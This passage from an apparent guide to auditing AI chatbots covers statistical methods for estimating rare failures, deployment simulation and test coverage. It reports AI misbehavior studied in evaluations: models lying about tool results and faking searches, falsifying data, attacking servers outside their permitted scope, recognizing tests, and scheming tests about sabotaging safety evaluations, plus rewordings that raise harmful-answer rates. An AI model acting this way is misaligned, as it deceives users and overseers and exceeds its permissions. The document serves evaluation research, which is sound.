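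Researchers can use this spread in failure probability across queries to predict from a small test how many queries would fail after many attempts. They have typically plotted the share of queries that failed within one attempt, two attempts and so on, then extended a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this is unreliable because the plotted values all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and because the line may only become straight after more attempts than the test includes. They instead fit a curve to the per-query probabilities and collect extra answers to the queries that have failed least. Their predictions were more accurate than those from the straight-line method, but they assume that each attempt is a fresh try at the same query, so they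 would underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### Estimating a rare failure with fewer answers

Suppose a query fails once in 10,000 answers. Measuring that directly takes tens of thousands of answers, and 500 would show no failure about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. It works as follows:

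1. The auditor prepares an altered version of the model that fails more often.
2. The altered version answers the query k times, and a grader marks each answer as a failure or not.
3. For each failure, the auditor calculates how probable that exact answer is under the original model and under the altered one, and divides the first number by the second. The result is the answer's weight.
4. The auditor adds up the weights of the failures and divides by k. This gives the estimated failure probability of the original model.

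For example, suppose the altered version fails in 100 of 500 answers, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original model.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every answer that the original can. It can still be far off in a single test if a few answers receive most of the weight, which happens when the two versions differ too much. An altered version that fails more often yields more failures to count, but it also tends to differ more from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the queries and chose the one they expected to give the smallest error.

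Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from 10,000 direct answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked on flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of answers needed most where failures were rarest. But the comparison left out queries with no failures in 10,000 direct answers, so it does not show how accurate the method is for the very rarest failures. They tested only single-turn queries, on models that do not reason before answering.

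The main obstacle for auditors is access. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to build the altered version, so a developer could use their method but an outsider with only a public chatbot could not. Newer estimators have similar requirements. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses a second version of the model that fails more often. It reports beating importance sampling on one small model, with up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, which have so far been demonstrated on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

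A precise estimate for one query may also be a poor guide to the same query in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts for 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest rewording.

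### Dividing a budget between queries and answers

An auditor who can afford 5,000 answers could ask 5,000 queries once each or 1,000 queries five times each. For estimating a failure rate, 5,000 queries are better. With M queries and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

data variance / M + prediction variance / (Mk)

More queries reduce both terms, whereas more answers per query reduce only the second. The same relationship can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

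effective n = Mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the data variance as a share of the total variance. It is 0 if every query is equally likely to fail, and 1 if each query either always fails or never does. With M = 1,000 queries, five answers each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 5,000 / 3, or about 1,667. Raising the number of answers to 50 each requires another 45,000 answers and increases the effective sample only to about 1,961. The effective sample cannot exceed M/ρ, which is 2,000 here, however many answers each query gets.

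A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. A rough fit to the five-answer counts from Broadwater and Broadwater gives about 0.6 for Qwen and 0.5 for Gemma. At 0.6, their first run of 28,470 Qwen answers had an effective size of about 8,400. The second run had thirty times as many answers, but its effective size was only about 9,400.

Even a small ρ matters when there are few queries. The European Broadcasting Union's study of news answers collected 2,709 answers to just 30 questions. If ρ were 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 273 independent answers, and the margin of error around the 45% would be about six percentage points instead of two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives real cases from two popular benchmarks with related questions, where accounting for the relationship made the standard error up to three times larger. Tripling the standard error means the effective sample is one-ninth the size.

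Other researchers have reached the same rule in different settings. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that for a fixed total number of answers, one answer per query gives the smallest variance, as long as new queries cost nothing extra. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and changes to the prompt for under 3%, so the best plan was to add questions first. Rewording had little effect on average accuracy on MMLU, but a very large effect on the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues studied.

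Asking new queries is also more likely to catch at least one failure than repeating the same ones. Suppose all the health chatbot's missed emergencies come from one query in 1,000, and the chatbot misses the emergency in 10% of its answers to each of those queries, for an overall rate of one in 10,000. Asking 3,000 random queries once each has a 26% chance of finding a missed emergency. Asking 300 random queries ten times each produces the same number of answers but has an 18% chance.

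Repeated answers become worthwhile when queries are expensive. If a new query costs C and each answer costs c to generate and grade, the best number of answers per query for estimating a failure rate is about

k = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If a doctor charges $20 to write a query, a model grades each answer for 20 cents, and ρ is 0.5, the best number of answers per query is about ten. If a doctor has to grade each answer for $10 instead, the best number falls to one or two.

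Auditors also need to repeat queries when their conclusion is about those particular queries. A regulator might list 200 questions about suicide that a chatbot must always handle safely. Once the auditor has asked all 200, there are no others to sample, so the data variance disappears, as the variance formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also implies. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the answers, and only more answers to the same questions can reduce it. Repetition is also necessary if the concern is an attacker who can ask one question hundreds of times, because a low failure rate per answer then offers little protection.

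### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

A query's probability of failure is more informative than a pass or fail result. Two queries may both pass an ordinary test even though one fails once in a million answers and the other once in a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these probabilities to predict the failure probability of the worst query in a set much larger than the one tested.

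The method first estimates the failure probability p of every query in the test and converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then plots the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

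Suppose one in 100 of the health chatbot's queries has at least a 0.01% chance of failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. A straight line through those two points would put the failure rate at about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 5% for the worst in a million. An auditor could make this forecast from 1,000 queries without seeing any of them fail in ordinary use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

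These tests were easier than a real audit. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries. Both sets also came from the same source. To save money, most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method was right in 75% of cases when predicting whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

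Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a single sentence. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they could accurately predict the highest probabilities in the other 70%. But this was a much easier forecast than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller and rewordings of the same request could fall into both.

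Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem when they applied the forecast to real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They identify three sources of error. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true line bends, the forecast may be too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks, because the forecast then describes only the other kinds and may be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably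 include none of these, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred.

A better way of drawing the line cannot fix this if the common queries provide no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, an option available to developers but not to outside auditors. A high forecast is still a good reason to delay a release, even when the test found no failures. A low forecast is much weaker evidence for going ahead, because its accuracy depends on how well the auditor's sample represents the queries people will really ask.

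## Drawing queries from real use, and what hand-picked prompts add

The same failures can give very different rates, depending on which population the auditor chooses. The health chatbot contradicts what a user said earlier about 1,000 times a month. That is 0.1% of all conversations, but 2% of the conversations long enough to contain the failure. If the month's conversations include four million answers, and each contradiction is a single answer, it is also 0.025% of answers. All three figures are correct, but an owner with a tolerable rate of 1% would accept the chatbot on the first and third and reject it on the second.

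Statisticians use the term "sampling frame" for the list from which an auditor actually draws. Ideally it matches the population that the conclusion is about, but with chat logs it rarely does. To draw a random sample from logs, the auditor:

1. names the population, such as all conversations with the health chatbot in October
2. chooses the unit, either whole conversations or single answers
3. decides which records to leave out, and counts them
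4. removes details that could identify users
5. draws at random from what remains, giving every unit the same chance.

The choice of unit changes the sample. If the auditor draws single answers, long conversations turn up more often, because a conversation with fifteen answers has fifteen times as many chances of selection as a conversation with one.

Exclusions do more damage because nobody can see the conversations they removed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees and anyone using the API. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software could not handle, and automatically removed identifying information from the rest.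 They say their rates best describe this filtered traffic.

For a health chatbot, the same exclusions could remove some of the conversations that matter most. People may choose a temporary chat because their question is embarrassing or frightening. Attached files would include test results and photographs of rashes. A privacy filter that deletes a user's age also changes the query, since good advice about chest pain may differ for patients aged 25 and 75. Suppose the exclusions remove 20% of conversations, and the rest contain one missed emergency in 10,000. If missed emergencies are ten times as common in the excluded conversations, the overall rate is 2.8 in 10,000, and auditors could not discover this by sampling more of the remaining conversations.

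The dates of the queries matter too. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's life than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues had drawn queries from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been a better guide.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

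Before a new model's release there are no logs of its behavior, but the old model's logs still show what people ask. Williams and colleagues used them for what they call deployment simulation, which has five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
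3. An automated auditor searches these answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. They fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior and grade the answers. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the first step keeps the earlier conversation, the method can catch failures that appear late, such as the health chatbot's contradictions. But the old model wrote all the earlier answers and the new model writes only one, so the simulation does not show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

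The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

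They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in only 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they gave no prediction because no model failed on any of the prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine correct to the simulation's eight.

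The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were ten in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about seven. Some errors were much larger, as these results from Williams and colleagues show (rates are per 100,000 answers).

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
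|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, since lies about tools tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The forecast was worst in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have given an estimate about three times too low.

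Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming no change from last period's rates, but the test did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. They point out that it scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that much in those categories. Auditors also can't tell before release which categories will change that much. An auditor who already has last period's rates should therefore use the simulation to notice large changes, and should not expect it to improve every estimate.

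The simulation beat rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the real rates, and they caution against treating this result as confirmatory.

To find out where the errors came from, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the queries the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation explained most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. Any auditor with logs can run the same check on the current system before trusting a forecast about the next one.

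Replaying is harder when the model uses tools. Web pages and files change, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

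The search for unlisted misbehavior has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated auditor would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new. That is consistent with Williams and colleagues' prediction that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. But the threshold assumes that the auditor recognizes every new kind that appears at least ten times, and success with one fairly common behavior is weak evidence for that.

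### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have private logs. One public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

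The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

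It is much weaker still for agentic failures, which arise when a model works through many steps with tools. Sheahan and Carroll counted six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat is of little use for studying such work, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

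Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned actions rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Their test also included all the deployed product's safeguards. An outsider who uses the programming interface may be testing something different, as Pu and colleagues found when they compared the interface with ChatGPT.

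Sheahan and Carroll then extended the method to other companies' models, for which they had no private logs. They ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through fifteen models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings of these eleven were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 (1 would be perfect agreement) and the same order for 53 of 55 pairs of models.

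The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists largely of brief everyday chats, while Petri tests for deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Everyday failures may reflect a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behavior, in which case an easily run test on ordinary prompts would provide some evidence about serious risks. The more cautious explanation is that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals, largely determine Petri's overall score as well, in which case the agreement would provide little evidence about high-stakes behavior.

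The two rankings may also be similar simply because both methods show models improving over time. Any two measures that improve with each generation will rank a mixture of old and new models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time, with Petri's high-stakes scores kept separate from the rest, would be more informative. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the WildChat ranking, but both judges came from OpenAI and could share a preference for its models.

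### How much a query looks like a test

Real queries also reduce evaluation awareness, because they contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% for traditional evaluations, whether they were public or private and whether they tested ability or alignment. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

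These figures show that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it noticed while doing the task or behaved differently as a result. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of whether it noticed. In that reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of production conversations and in 26.8% of samples from a group of tests for scheming, which means covertly working against its developers or users. Nearly all the mentions in these tests came from one of the group's 15 datasets, which concerned sabotaging safety evaluations, and eight of the other datasets had none.

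A model that graded the reasoning rated awareness as a much stronger influence on decisions in the scheming tests than in real use. But this is an interpretation of what GPT-5.2 wrote, and Williams and colleagues did not test whether awareness caused the behavior. To show that it did, a researcher would have to add or remove signs of a test without changing the task, then compare failure rates.

Telling a model that it is in real use does not reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this in a system prompt still indicated 15–55% of the time that they were in an evaluation, apparently because of the style of the prompts. The paper also notes that a scheming model might detect a test and not act on it. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports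 that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only a model's activations. It scored above 0.7 for each of six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Newer models may also notice simulations more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra's actions were seriously misaligned in 34 tasks and Sol's in 73, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation, the drop was 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness still might.

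A large sample does not solve this problem. The safety organization Apollo Research ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Given this awareness and the few days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

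Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models have taken such actions after wrongly calling real systems simulated, so the belief is not very reassuring.

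### Where hand-picked prompts are better

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. By the zero-failure formula, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also contain no opportunity for a failure that depends on a new ability, and someone then has to write or select queries that create one.

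OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It took some of the hardest problems from the same hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer on a server that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra did so in none. A random sample of chats would not have revealed this difference, because such situations hardly ever arise in them. OpenAI warns that Astra's result does not show that it would respect every boundary in real use.

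No single factor converts failure rates on such prompts into failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, according to Williams and colleagues, it produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 answers and disallowed sexual content in 110.2, about eight times as often. Judging by the hard prompts alone, violence would have looked like the bigger problem.

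Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them also tend to make its successor look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 queries, and an auditor keeps the 100 it happened to fail on. If the same model answers those 100 again, it will fail on about ten, an apparent 90% drop in failures with no change to the model. The auditor can avoid this error by running the old model again alongside the new one. But the set will still consist of prompts that exposed the old model's weaknesses, and few will expose weaknesses unique to the new one. Such a set would miss calculator hacking, for example, because no earlier model had done it.

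Hard prompts and real use can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model has become worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports results from conversations with realistic but adversarial simulated users. In these conversations, the share of answers that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users, and it is investigating the difference.

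The simulated users may have been unlike real ones, or the increase may be real but the failures too rare for an auditor to notice it. For GPT-5.4, self-harm failures occurred in about four of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, an auditor would need about 210,000 real answers from each model for an 80% chance of noticing that the failures had tripled. With a smaller live sample, finding no increase is not a good reason to dismiss the result from the hard prompts.

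## Covering kinds of input that real use may not show

If 2% of the health chatbot's users write in Tagalog, 2% are over eighty, and the two are unrelated, about one conversation in 2,500 will involve a user who fits both descriptions. An auditor would need about 7,500 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor can write a query for this case directly, but only after noticing that it is missing. Software testers developed measures of coverage to find such gaps.

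The oldest coverage measures concern code. Testers record which lines of a program their tests run, or which branches of each "if" statement. Tests that run 60% of the lines cannot find a fault in the other 40%, and even tests that run every line can miss faults, because a line may work for one value and fail for another.

Code coverage is nearly useless for a language model. Every query goes through the same routines for multiplying large tables of numbers, so even "hello" runs almost all the code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes covering regions of meaning instead. A program converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar queries, and the auditor checks that every group contains some tests. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the model. If the health chatbot has a rule that sends anyone who mentions chest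 pain to the emergency services, the audit should include a query that triggers that rule.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose an auditor describes every query by ten conditions, such as language, topic, tone, spelling and the user's age, each with four possible values. That makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, too many to test. But a failure may require only two particular values together, such as Tagalog and an age over eighty. There are 45 pairs of conditions, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 such pairs of values to test. Each query contains 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 16 queries.

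Testers call a set of tests that includes every such pair a covering array. The smallest possible size is generally unknown, according to NIST, but for ten conditions with four values, 28 queries are enough:

1. For the first five conditions, the auditor uses a standard table of 16 rows that contains every pair of values. Each row becomes a query.
2. Each of the other five conditions gets a "twin" among the first five and copies its value. The 16 queries now cover every pair except those in which twins have different values.
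3. Twins can differ in 12 ways (4 × 3). For each way, the auditor adds one query in which the first five conditions all take one value and their twins all take the other.

Testing larger combinations takes many more queries. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) suggest in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the actual number may be up to two or three times the theoretical minimum.

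| Combinations to cover | How many there are | Minimum queries | Three times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 16 | 48 |
| Sets of three | 7,680 | 64 | 192 |
| Sets of four | 53,760 | 256 | 768 |
| Sets of six | 860,160 | 4,096 | 12,288 |

An auditor can also start from queries that already exist. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations. Twenty-eight queries with randomly chosen values would cover about 84% of the pairs, and the auditor could then write queries for the remaining pairs.

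Testers concentrate on small combinations because most of the software faults they have studied need only a few conditions to occur. Kuhn (2012), in slides also titled *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. Kuhn and colleagues report that in the 109 medical device recalls with records detailed enough to analyze, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it caught over 80% of some types of fault but only about half of others. NIST now says that testing all combinations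 of four to six conditions is as good as testing everything, "within reason".

This may not hold for a chatbot. A medical device has a fixed list of settings, but the auditor came up with the ten conditions, so a failure might depend on something not among them, such as the phrase "it's probably nothing". Programmers write conditions into code one at a time, which may be why faults usually involve so few. A language model has no such conditions, and every word of a query can affect the answer. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their claim to software whose inputs take a few separate values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Their claim therefore doesn't cover the health chatbot's contradictions, which appear only after the tenth turn.

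An audit that covers each pair only once can also miss failures by chance. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of its answers to Tagalog speakers over eighty. A single query covering that pair will probably get a safe answer, and the auditor needs 14 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Fourteen versions of each of the 28 queries would make 392, which is still practical. The versions should differ in wording, since wording can greatly affect how often a query fails. If all 392 answers are safe, the auditor can say that no pair on the list often causes a failure by itself, but cannot rule out failures that require three conditions together or a condition that nobody listed.

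### When dividing the input space helps

Covering pairs is a form of partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try some from each. It works perfectly when every group is homogeneous, meaning that either all its inputs fail or none do, because one test per group is then enough. The inputs to real programs can seldom be divided this way. Chatbot inputs are even harder to divide, because the same query can fail on one attempt and pass on the next.

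Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found that partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure than picking inputs at random. They concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective, because dividing up the inputs takes work. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this counterintuitive, varied the assumptions and got much the same result.

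The formulas explain it. For n random queries and an overall failure rate of p, the detection probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as before. If the auditor instead draws n₁ queries from a group with failure rate p₁, n₂ from a group with failure rate p₂, and so on, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

Suppose an auditor has 300 queries to look for the health chatbot's missed emergencies, which occur in 100 of a million conversations. The auditor can either draw all 300 at random or sort the conversations into 20 groups and draw 15 from each. All the missed emergencies fall into one group.

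| Division | Size of the group with the failures | Failure rate in that group | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All conversations | 0.01% | 3% |
| 20 topics of equal size | 5% of conversations | 0.2% | 3% |
| 20 topics of unequal size | 20% of conversations | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 20 groups, one of them for roundabout descriptions of a heart attack or stroke | 0.2% of conversations | 5% | 54% |

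Dividing conversations into equal topics doesn't help here, because the failure rate in the emergency topic is 20 times the overall rate but the topic gets only a twentieth of the queries. Unequal topics make the audit worse, because a fifth of all conversations get a twentieth of the queries. Only the last division helps, because the auditor guessed where the failures were. Hamlet and Taylor likewise concluded that partition testing is most valuable when testers build narrow groups around the failures they expect.

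An auditor who doesn't know where the failures are can still do at least as well as random testing by drawing from each group of inputs in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review a proof that no other rule guarantees this wherever the failures lie. With n tests, the chance of missing every failure under proportional sampling is the geometric mean of the groups' pass rates, weighted by size, raised to the power n. For random testing, it is the arithmetic mean with the same weights, raised to the same power, and the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean. Any other rule gives some group less than its share of tests, and all the failures might be in that group.

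The guarantee brings only a modest gain. When researchers planted errors in published programs, a refined version of proportional sampling beat random testing by about 7.5% on average. Proportional sampling would also give the narrow emergency group less than one of the 300 queries, and so lose nearly all the benefit of a good guess about where the failures are. Chen and colleagues recommend it for testers who have no such information, and say that others may do better with a different allocation.

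The benefit of covering each kind of input can also disappear if the tests take too long or cost too much. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2014) considered an ideal method that tries exactly one input from each homogeneous group. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to check 90% of a program's inputs, the ideal method is slower on average once each of its tests takes more than 41 milliseconds. Queries that a doctor writes for $20 each can cost a hundred times as much as queries from a log, so they need to target likely failures.

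### Finding failures or testing expected use

Testers have long disagreed about whether to search for faults or to imitate expected use, as an auditor does when sampling from logs. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared the two approaches by how often a program would fail after its developers had fixed everything the tests found. Neither approach was always better. Suppose one audit of the health chatbot finds ten faults that each affect one conversation in a million, and another finds a single fault that affects one in 1,000. Fixing the single fault prevents 100 times as many failures as fixing the other ten.

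Frankl and colleagues counted every failure equally, but a few missed heart attacks may matter more than many missing warnings. They also assumed that a fix removes the failure and causes no others, which is doubtful when the fix is retraining a language model.

The argument against relying on expected use is that it may be unknown or about to change. A new product has no record of use, and different users may want different things from it. Chen and colleagues also cite the argument that software should cope with unusual inputs however rarely they arise. Hamlet and Taylor were skeptical of partition testing in general, but thought it the only way to deal with catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they don't appear until it is too late. They warned, however, that passing a set of targeted tests is no longer a reason for confidence once developers have fixed the faults those tests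 exposed. Auditors can also use queries from targeted groups in estimating the failure rate, but only if they weight each group by its share of real use.

### Coverage inside neural networks

A neural network has no "if" statements to cover, so researchers looked instead at its neurons, the small units whose activations make up its internal state. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set level, and argued that it measured thorough testing much better than code coverage did. On three networks that read handwritten digits, all 10,000 images in the standard test set activated only 58–84% of the neurons, which seemed to leave many for further tests to activate.

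Later work found problems with neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%, and that unusual failures remain to be found after it reaches 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports limited correlation between coverage and a network's resistance to inputs that someone has altered to fool it.

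Most of these studies used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of neuron coverage on language models. They altered inputs in two ways, one that made the model give a wrong answer and one that did not. If coverage reveals errors, the alterations that caused wrong answers should raise it much more. The difference in coverage was only 0.32%, so nearly all the added coverage came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the search for inputs that fool the model increased the number found by less than 5%.

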